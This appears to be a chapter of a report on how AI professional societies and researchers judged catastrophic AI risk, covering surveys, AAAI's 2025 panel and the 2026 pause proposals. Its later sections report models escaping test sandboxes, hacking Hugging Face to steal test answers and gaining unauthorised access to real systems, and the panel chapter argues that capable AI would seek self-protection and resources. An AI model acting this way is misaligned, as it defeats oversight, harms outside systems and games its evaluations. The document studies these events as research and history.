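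The ACM's older concern with system failure continued alongside its newer concern with AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Carl Landwehr, a principal author of the ACM's statement on the incident, called its scale unprecedented but "not especially surprising" to computer scientists, and thought future incidents were almost certain.

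In 2026 the council published briefs on agentic AI, on AI-assisted programming, and on whether organisations should buy models or build their own. The last two subjects matter most to people who use AI at work, because they need to know whether a program is reliable and who pays if it isn't. Agentic AI, systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision, is closer to what worried Wiener. An agent that works alone for hours can do a lot of damage before anyone thinks of stopping it, even if it isn't especially intelligent. The ACM's governing Council does not appear to have adopted any position that mentions extinction or loss of control.

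## Polls of AI researchers and AAAI's 2025 panel

The societies' silence about extinction could mean that most members thought the risk negligible, that members disagreed about it, or that their leaders preferred easier subjects. Asking members is the simplest way to find out, and in 2016 Oren Etzioni, a member of AAAI's 2008 panel, put a question to the association's fellows.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

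AAAI names people as fellows for a long record of important work. Etzioni asked 193 fellows when they thought people would achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom had defined it. Eighty (41 per cent) replied. *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, gives the share who chose each answer.

| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
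| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away to be "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He could therefore add the last two rows together and claim that 92.5 per cent of the fellows did not expect superintelligence within that horizon. He concluded that few experts thought AI was a threat to humanity.

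Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell added up different rows, leaving out only the fellows who answered "never". They pointed out that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Both totals are correct, and both rely on the same 54 people. Russell was one of them and was surprised to be counted among those who saw no threat.

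Dafoe and Russell objected mainly that Etzioni had asked about timing and then drawn a conclusion about danger. Bostrom had argued for starting work early without claiming that superintelligence was close. They wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore any climate catastrophe more than 25 years away. The comparison holds only if starting early helps. It clearly does with climate change, but in 2016 a researcher could reasonably doubt that anyone knew enough about future machines to do useful work on controlling them, and Etzioni's poll had no bearing on that question either.

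They preferred the survey that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had carried out in 2012 and 2013, which Etzioni had criticised. It included the 100 most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machines would be on balance bad or extremely bad for humanity. The question did concern danger, but the 15 per cent covers everything from a somewhat worse world to human extinction, so it is not an estimate of extinction alone.

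Müller and Bostrom's other respondents were less typical of the field. According to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reposted account of the survey, one group came from AGI conferences in Oxford that the two men had organised or hosted. About 64 per cent of these delegates completed the survey, against 31 per cent of everyone invited, and the delegates tended to expect human-level machines sooner than the other respondents. Dafoe and Russell avoided this problem by citing only the answers of the most-cited researchers.

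Etzioni replied in November 2016 and apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said his main point had been that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data. That was a good principle, but he still had no data on how dangerous the fellows thought superintelligence would be.

### The surveys of conference authors

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues asked about danger in surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gave the full results of the two later surveys and compared them with those of 2016.

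| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 22% | 17% | 15% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance of an extremely good long-run outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad one, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share wanting society to give AI safety research a higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

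The chances of good and bad outcomes are conditional on somebody eventually building machines able to do every task. Slate Star Codex reports that the 2016 survey contacted 1,634 people. In 2023 the researchers added four publication venues, including AAAI's own conference, to the original two. Authors from the new venues held much the same opinions as the rest, so the 2023 survey is also reasonable evidence of what people who publish with AAAI thought.

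In October 2015, Dietterich and Horvitz called the risks of losing control "very small and far in the future". The researchers who answered Grace's survey the next year broadly agreed about the timing, since they put human-level machines 45 years away. But they also put the chance of something like extinction at one in twenty, which is more than "very small" suggests.

Many respondents also took the possibility of an intelligence explosion more seriously than AAAI's 2008 panel had. Grace and colleagues described the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In all three surveys, the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct. Respondents were more sceptical about a sudden jump in AI's abilities. The median respondent gave only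 a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of reaching human level, but a 60 per cent chance within 30 years.

The panel's old irritation with the public persisted alongside these opinions. In 2023, 55 per cent of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can consistently believe that most worried people are confused and that the danger is real, so somebody who hears only the complaint will misjudge what researchers think.

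Grace and colleagues also presented respondents with Russell's argument that an advanced AI will carry out the literal request and not the intention behind it, a point Wiener had made with the story of the monkey's paw. In 2023, 54 per cent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other AI problems. They generally did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Dietterich and Horvitz had taken nearly the same position in 2015.

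### How far to trust the 5 per cent

Newspapers focused on the 2023 figure when the first version of the paper appeared in January 2024. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines that were all variations on a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure was a median, or middle answer, and the answers varied widely. When Grace and colleagues asked directly about extinction, the median was 5 per cent but the mean was 16.2 per cent. Five researchers who answered 0, 2, 5, 20 and 54 per cent would produce the same median and mean without agreeing on 5 per cent.

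Grace's team put three versions of that question to different people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the basic version, which asked how likely people thought AI progress was to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another version asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause such an outcome, and the last limited the basic question to the next 100 years.

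| Version of the question | Responses | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median probability given for a disaster caused by losing control of AI was twice the median for a disaster caused by AI in general, even though the first is one kind of the second and so can't be more probable. Perhaps a specific story is easier to imagine than a general one. But the doubling exaggerates the difference between the two sets of answers, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The share who answered 10 per cent or more was only four points higher for loss of control, but that took it past half and so moved the median from one popular answer to the next.

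Wording mattered much more for dates. The 2023 respondents gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When asked about every *occupation* instead, they gave 2116, although an occupation is presumably made up of tasks. Answers also depended on whether the survey fixed the probability and asked for a year, or fixed the year and asked for a probability. Respondents put the even chance 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Given this spread, a small change to the wording of Etzioni's poll, which had a single question with a dividing line at 25 years, could have produced quite different shares on each side of that line.

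Low response rates are a separate weakness. In 2023 AI Impacts emailed researchers at 18,459 working addresses, and 85 per cent did not respond. If none of those non-respondents would have put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, the true share of researchers who would do so is about 7 per cent, not 47. Grace and colleagues found that most groups they could identify responded at similar rates, which makes such an extreme case unlikely, but worried researchers may still have been somewhat more willing to answer.

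A self-selected audience can give very different estimates from researchers. People at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a slightly modified version of the basic question before the event began. Their mean estimate was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' mean.

Surveys by other teams suggest the same mixture of general optimism and substantial worry. In a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguistics researchers, 36 per cent thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In another study that year, AI experts gave a median chance of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent. Superforecasters may be better at estimating probabilities than AI researchers are, but neither group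 has a record of predicting extinctions.

A larger sample alone does not solve any of these problems. A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had 53 per cent more respondents than Grace's largest, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts its response rate at 4 per cent and says the team did not clearly explain how it chose whom to ask. AI Impacts was comparing a rival's survey with its own, but a low response rate is still a fair criticism.

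The surveys are poor evidence for any particular probability of extinction, but much better evidence that a large minority of publishing AI researchers, and possibly a majority, thought the risk too high to ignore. Seniority made little difference to the answers in 2023, so this view was not confined to graduate students.

### The leaders' letter of April 2023

Six months before the 2023 survey, 19 people who had led AAAI or were about to lead it published an open letter on AAAI's website. They included Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich and Grosz. The Future of Life Institute had just called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the signatories said they wanted to offer "a balanced perspective".

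They listed errors, bias, threats to privacy, new tools for bad actors and effects on jobs. They did not mention extinction or loss of control, and came closest when they encouraged study of AI's "longer-term effects" on people and society. They asked governments to pay for research on large models and to "insightfully regulate applications", and asked companies to let university researchers use their models. They did not support a pause or any limit on research.

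The letter's list agrees fairly well with what conference authors said that autumn when asked about 11 possible harms over the next 30 years. The spread of false information worried the most respondents, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79 per cent, and 73 per cent were as concerned about AI helping dangerous groups make weapons such as engineered viruses. A catastrophe caused by a powerful system with badly set goals ranked seventh by extreme concern alone. The leaders left this last harm out of their letter, although many of their colleagues were worried about it.

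The signatories listed their terms as AAAI president but said the opinions were their own, so the letter was not an official position. It seems to have been written so that all 19 could sign it. Dietterich and Horvitz had written more about superintelligence in 2015 than the group did in 2023, so the need for agreement may explain the letter's omission of the subject better than a loss of interest does.

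The signatories also urged AAAI and its members to add tracks on ethics and responsibility to their main conferences. AAAI's 2025 conference had a special track on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. Soares and colleagues had presented their work on corrigibility at an AAAI workshop ten years earlier. A track gives such work more prestige than a workshop does, because its papers go through the conference's own review, but accepting a paper does not mean that AAAI endorses its conclusions.

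### The make-up of the 2025 panel

In 2024, AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, commissioned the next presidential panel on AI's future. She chose 24 researchers, who worked with her from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly through monthly calls. They met in person for one day in January 2025. At least five of them, Horvitz, Selman, Tambe, Dietterich and Etzioni, had sat on the 2008 panel. Russell was a member this time, so the panel included both sides of the 2016 quarrel.

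AAAI (2025) published *Future of AI Research* in March. Rossi had announced it at the association's conference, according to *Report on the future of AI research* (Smith, 2025). The AAAI report has 17 chapters, on subjects including reasoning, robots, hardware, sustainability and geopolitics. The 2008 panel had considered little besides AI's long-term future, whereas the 2025 report also covers the field's everyday concerns and discusses the long-term future mainly in the chapters on AGI and on ethics and safety.

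Rossi also wanted the views of the wider AAAI community, which the 2008 panel had not sought. An online survey drew 475 responses. Respondents came mostly from North America (53 per cent), Asia (20 per cent) and Europe (19 per cent). About 67 per cent worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research, and around a fifth were students. The survey therefore leaned towards people outside the companies that were building the most capable systems.

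Respondents could also choose which subjects to answer questions on. About 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, but only 31 per cent answered those on robots. Most of the percentages in the ethics and safety chapter correspond to whole numbers of people out of 160, which suggests that about a third of respondents answered its questions. People who skipped the safety questions probably care less about safety than people who answered them.

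The 2025 report has much the same status as the 2009 report. A notice at the front describes the findings as the opinions of the panel's members, and there is no sign that AAAI's executive council adopted them.

### The panel's account of catastrophe

Russell and Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, chaired the chapter on ethics and safety, which contains the plainest statement of the catastrophic risk claim in any report AAAI has commissioned. They quoted Turing's 1951 remark that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and called this the obvious consequence of making machines more capable than people. They wrote that because goals are so hard to specify correctly, AI systems will very likely end up with goals that conflict with ours, and people would be unable to stop them. They added that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself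 and gain resources.

The chairs also explained why the field had avoided the subject. AI had gone through several "winters", when it failed to deliver what its researchers had promised and other computer scientists lost respect for it. AI researchers learned not to speculate about the future and left that to philosophers such as Bostrom. This history gives a more sympathetic explanation of the 2009 report, which may have treated the danger as a worry of "lay people" partly because respectable AI researchers were not supposed to talk about it.

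If Russell and Conitzer are right, the shift since 2009 has partly been a change in what researchers were willing to say. The surveys fit this, since the median estimate of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent from 2016 to 2023 while support for safety research rose from 49 to 70 per cent. But nobody ran a comparable survey of conference authors in 2009, so there is no way to tell how many were privately worried then.

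Conitzer and Russell argued that AI ethics and AI safety both concern present and future harms. A self-driving car that runs over pedestrians is unsafe now, they said, and building AI with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be morally wrong. They also considered the suspicion that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem important and to distract people from harm the companies are already causing. They doubted that a company gains much by telling people its technology will end humanity, though they accepted that a sense of inevitability could discourage people from responding.

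Developers could now guide a model with instructions in plain English, such as asking it to answer as a wise and peaceful person would, an idea that most AI researchers would have laughed at five years earlier. But Conitzer and Russell called existing alignment methods "extremely brittle" and doubted that they were the right way to proceed.

The chapter's section on what to do next consists almost entirely of questions. The chairs asked what early signs might show that AI systems are escaping human control, whether anyone can formally prove that a neural network is safe, and whether AI research should go through ethics review as medical research does. The IEEE's committee had gone further on each of these subjects in 2016, when it recommended review boards and named three events that should trigger a special review. Russell and Conitzer gave no probabilities and did not propose stopping or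 postponing any type of research.

Russell, who wrote the chapter, had been making this argument for a decade, so the chapter is no more a measure of average opinion than the IEEE's chapter by safety researchers was. But AAAI included Russell's chapter in its published report, while the IEEE published its book without the safety researchers' chapter.

The survey results printed beside it are milder. When asked about the most pressing ethical challenges, 75 per cent of those who answered chose misinformation, 59 per cent privacy and 49 per cent responsibility. Nearly 72 per cent wanted technical research on safety and 61 per cent wanted regulation. About 56 per cent thought people working on short-term and long-term concerns should coordinate better. None of the published results estimates the chance of catastrophe, so they cannot show whether the 5 per cent estimate from earlier surveys had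 changed.

### What AAAI's respondents thought about AGI

The most widely reported result came from the chapter on AGI, whose outside contributors included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Of those who answered, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* presents this as 76 per cent of all 475 respondents, but probably fewer people answered the question, because respondents chose which subjects to answer questions on.

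According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel thought current systems were poor at long-term planning, could not keep learning after training and had no proper memory of events. Rossi said in IBM's *Beyond big models* that researchers should combine different approaches and "focus on how intelligence works". In the chapter on reasoning, about 62 per cent of respondents thought that a system with human-level reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, that is, based on explicit logical rules, as AI programs were before deep learning.

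Respondents also had to choose between two aims for the field. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a post on a discussion forum, reports that 77 per cent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 per cent preferred pursuing AGI directly. A respondent could choose the first option out of concern about AI systems that invent facts or hiring programs that are biased, without considering extinction.

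The Decoder also reports that 70 per cent of respondents opposed halting research until safety mechanisms were ready, and 82 per cent thought that AGI built by private companies should be under public control. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47 per cent of them prioritised acceptable risk over AGI and also opposed a halt. These views are compatible, because someone who doubts that current methods lead to AGI has less reason to stop using them and may hope that safety research will keep up.

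Conference authors had been more evenly divided in 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. About 35 per cent chose slower, 27 per cent the current speed and 39 per cent faster. These results are hard to compare with AAAI's because slowing down is a much smaller step than stopping until someone has solved safety.

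Panel members continued the discussion in public. Rossi moderated a webinar with Horvitz, Russell and fellow panel member Holger Hoos. UMBC's *The Past, Present and Future of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) advertised it as covering both AGI's potential and its "serious considerations". AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) introduces a video discussion of AGI from that December, and its *AAAI presidential panel* (2026) introduces another on how public perception of AI compares with reality.

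### The forecasts and the AI of late 2026

Recent events count against the more cautious forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar reward. A quarter of the experts gave a likelihood of 81 per cent, and another quarter gave only 30 per cent. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). An event with a 30 per cent chance of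 happening within 15 years can happen in the second year, but the experts who gave that figure were not expecting it.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran that survey, questioned experts again in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of software task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In April this was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave even odds of eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters gave even odds of eight hours by 2028.

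Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the actual doubling time was about 3.6 months. That figure is for tasks that models complete 50 per cent of the time, but if the length of tasks they complete 80 per cent of the time grows as quickly from its April level, it will pass eight hours early in 2027, about three years before the experts' date.

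The view of the 76 per cent who doubted that scaling would lead to AGI is harder to judge. Between 2024 and late 2026, developers changed how they trained models as well as making them bigger. A language model found much of the argument for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the proof came as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each step by strict logical rules. Supporters of symbolic methods could claim some credit for that checking. AI also still falls short of people at some ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees on any task it set them.

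The doubters were probably too confident about the weaknesses of the models they knew. Their scepticism could also have made a catastrophe seem more distant than it was, since people who think AGI needs an undiscovered idea will expect to have time to prepare. It is also possible to overestimate AI. In the AAAI survey, 79 per cent of respondents said that public perceptions of AI's abilities did not match reality, and Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who chaired the chapter on that subject, told Gizmodo that public discussion was too accepting of hype. Henry Kautz, who chaired the chapter on factual accuracy, told the same reporter that most people, including AI researchers, underestimated the best systems, and that perceptions lagged "about a year or two behind the technology". Progress over the following 20 months supported Kautz's view, at least in mathematics and programming.

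## The 2026 calls to slow AI research and who made them

In 2026, the best-known calls for a way to slow AI research came from the companies doing that research. In June, 15 months after AAAI's panel published its report, Claude's developer Anthropic asked for the means to carry out a coordinated pause. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement in July, and in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned the United Nations Security Council that people could lose control of AI.

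### Anthropic's proposal for a coordinated pause

Marina Favaro, who heads Anthropic's research institute, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the proposal in the company's *When AI builds itself* on 4 June. They reported that in May, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, up from the low single digits before February 2025. People still chose which problems to work on, but if Claude learned to do that too, it could design its own successor without them. The industry calls this process *recursive self-improvement*, and Good had expected it to end in an intelligence explosion. Favaro and Clark thought the occasional faults in current models might compound as each model built the next, until people lost control.

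They also gave a reason why the process might be slower than Good imagined. According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a job that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. If human checking takes up a fifth of the work and machines do the rest instantly, the whole job gets only five times faster. Human review of code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Having machines do all the checking would remove the limit, but people would then find it hardest to notice a mistake.

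Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced AI development. They expected Anthropic to pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. Someone would also have to decide what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Favaro and Clark warned that a company can hide a training run far more easily than a country can hide a missile silo. They wrote that Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but that this would mainly change which company led.

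Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, which Kuipers had applied to robots. The comparison holds only if a company would keep going after its rivals had stopped. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who exploits a cooperative partner gets 5 points instead of 3, so a promise to cooperate must be backed by a penalty. Anthropic said it was willing to pause if others did, which implies different preferences. If racing ahead of a paused rival were worth only 2 points, each company would do best by copying the other, and reliable inspections might be enough without a penalty. But Favaro and Clark also called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", so they apparently did not expect every competitor to share Anthropic's preferences.

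Competition law was another obstacle because it generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. Later that month, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a pause of the kind Anthropic had raised. This gives companies one reason to want a government involved.

OpenAI had taken a different position the day before Anthropic's proposal, saying that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*). It wanted democratic governments to set the rules. Anthropic's proposal was compatible with that, but Favaro and Clark did not specify who should make the decisions.

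### The statement of July 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached the internet. They then hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, attributed the behaviour to a drive for high scores rather than a longer-term scheme. The models had therefore pursued their goal by means that the people who set it would have forbidden, which is roughly what Wiener feared.

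A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI development would speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody had the means to slow the whole field. Their only request was that the US government support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

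The signatories wanted the ability to slow AI development but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, a narrower request than the headlines suggested. They proposed no agency, and no date or level of capability at which a slowdown should begin. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

On the first day, 1,134 AI staff signed a statement asking the US for a way to pace AI (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). That evening, akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) saved a copy of the list, which had 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones, nearly a quarter of the total. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By 4 August, more than 1,300 people had signed.

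Some signatories ran the research they were worried about, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Recruiters and sales staff also signed, so the number of signatures is not a count of researchers. It also leaves out everyone who saw the statement and chose not to sign. Despite their low response rates, Grace's surveys are a better guide to what a typical AI researcher thinks.

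The wording was broad enough for people who disagreed to sign, as their comments show. David Clyde, who helps train OpenAI's models, feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a badly planned slowdown could do more harm than good, and signed because he preferred planning to improvising in a crisis. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, made a similar argument and wanted any system to be based on measured risks rather than arbitrary thresholds.

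Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the employees' statement within hours, so it was not a revolt against their managers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. In its endorsement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said slower progress might be needed "at some point in the future".

The US government was already intervening in the release of models, though with few published rules. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of another model. Congressman Josh Gottheimer soon supported the request and went further than the signatories had, calling for "clear, mandatory rules" (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

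### Comparison with the letter of 1974

In both the biologists' letter and the AI employees' statement, the signatories wrote about research that they or their colleagues were doing and asked a government for help. The two documents differ most in what the signatories committed to do themselves.

| | Letter on recombinant DNA, July 1974 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 11 scientists, all named, writing as a committee of the National Academy of Sciences | 1,134 company employees on the first day, 267 of them anonymous |
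| Evidence of danger | A potential hazard, with no known accident | A possible loss of control, a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' break-out |
| Work they agreed to defer | Two types of experiment | None |
| Request to colleagues | Defer the same experiments | None |
| Request to government | An NIH committee to study the hazards and write guidelines | Support for international work on ways to slow AI development |
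| Next step they set | An international meeting early in 1975 | None |

Boyer and Cohen signed a letter that asked them to hold back some of their own future work. Nicholas Joseph, who headed the team that trains the models underlying Claude, was in a comparable position in 2026. He wrote that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous and that it seemed prudent to be able to slow down. But he and the other signatories did not promise in the statement to postpone anything.

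The vaguer request may have helped to attract signatures. Berg's committee had needed only a handful. Hadfield, who saw no present danger, would probably not have signed a statement that listed specific forbidden training runs, and several executives might also have refused.

It is too early to compare the results fully. The biologists took seven months to get from their letter to the Asilomar agreement, and by early December 2026 just over four months had passed since the July statement. But official bodies in Britain and France acted on the 1974 letter that same summer, which was easier because the letter described which experiments to postpone.

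### The training that OpenAI and Anthropic paused

Although the signatories promised nothing, two of their employers stopped some of their work that summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued. The company said that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring its models added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run them.

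*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause was OpenAI's first in any part of AI development over safety. The company's internal policy committed it to pausing if a model reached a "Critical" level of risk. On 7 August it decided that its unreleased model Astra might have reached that level in hacking. The IEEE's committee had proposed similar triggers for special review in 2016, but it wanted impartial experts involved, whereas OpenAI judged for itself whether Astra had reached the level.

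On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August.

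These pauses are the nearest equivalent in AI to the biologists' deferral, because the companies voluntarily held back valuable work that they thought might be dangerous. But both companies acted after their models had attacked real systems, while Berg's committee acted before anyone had reported an accident. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee who had signed the July statement, made a similar complaint on X: "Next time let's do it proactively". Anthropic had taken one earlier precaution in April, before it reported these incidents, when it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and fixed the tasks that rewarded cheating.

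The pauses also ended differently. Berg and his colleagues let an international meeting decide how the experiments should resume. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided when its own safeguards were good enough, though both brought in outsiders to study the incidents. Neither made its pause depend on what the other did. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that ad hoc decisions to slow down were not enough and that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" (*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

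The incidents explain the pauses better than the July statement does, though some people in the industry credited the statement. By the day after it appeared, Altman was saying that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, and Anthropic presented its measures as a response to its own failures. Anthropic also distinguished between a company's decision to put safety before speed and a system for slowing the whole field, which it said would need governments. The signatories had asked for help with such a system.

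The pauses weaken the idea that competition makes it impossible for any company to slow down alone. According to DIGIT, Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate but OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Two companies managed a few weeks of partial delay. This was much less than some signatories had in mind, and it happened while the two main rivals were both dealing with embarrassing security failures.

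### The Security Council and the charge of self-interest

On 23 September, Amodei and Altman testified to the UN Security Council. AP's *AI company leaders warn UN of risk to humanity* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people manage it badly. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". They urged the world's governments to agree on safeguards to keep the technology from becoming too powerful to control, and to stop any one company or country from holding too much of that power.

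Their warnings were much plainer than the 2015 open letter, which AAAI's president signed and which did not mention loss of control. They also went to a more powerful audience, the UN Security Council, which can pass resolutions that bind every UN member. But the United States and China, where the leading AI companies are, can each veto a resolution. Any resolution acting on the testimony would therefore need the agreement of the same two governments that would have to cooperate in a pause.

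Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and setting the terms of their own safety measures, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public, at a valuation near $1 trillion, only days before its June proposal.

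This charge could hold even if the warnings are sincere. In AAAI's 2025 report, Conitzer and Russell doubted that a company gains much by telling people its product may end humanity. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that the fear is an advertisement, but a weaker one to the claim that executives are truly afraid and still prefer rules that suit their companies. A pause could suit whichever company is ahead when it begins, because nobody would be allowed to catch up. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, who signed the July statement, complained that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. He wanted people to start designing a better system before a crisis produced a bad one.

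Other signatories replied to the suspicion more directly. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" because he opposed regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulators. He signed because he thought governments needed to understand what was coming. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation and thought the risks were too serious for voluntary commitments alone. OpenAI itself answered that elected governments should make the final decisions.

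These replies partly answer the critics, but a government can make the final decision and still rely on companies for the options it considers. Altman's remark that OpenAI had influenced the statement's wording supports the critics on this point. The best evidence against the critics is that both companies delayed training at their own expense, although a company about to sell shares also has a commercial reason to look responsible after a security failure. Europeans had similar suspicions about the American biologists, but the biologists could at least reply that they were deferring the same experiments they had asked everyone else to defer.

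### The societies and the people doing similar work

AAAI, the ACM and the IEEE had no formal part in the June proposal or the July statement, which came from companies and their employees. That year the ACM's policy council published briefs on agentic AI and related subjects, and members of AAAI's 2025 panel continued their public discussions, but none of this work took a position on slowing AI research. A society's council can adopt a resolution without press coverage, so confirming that the three were silent would require searching their minutes, policy pages and newsletters for those months.

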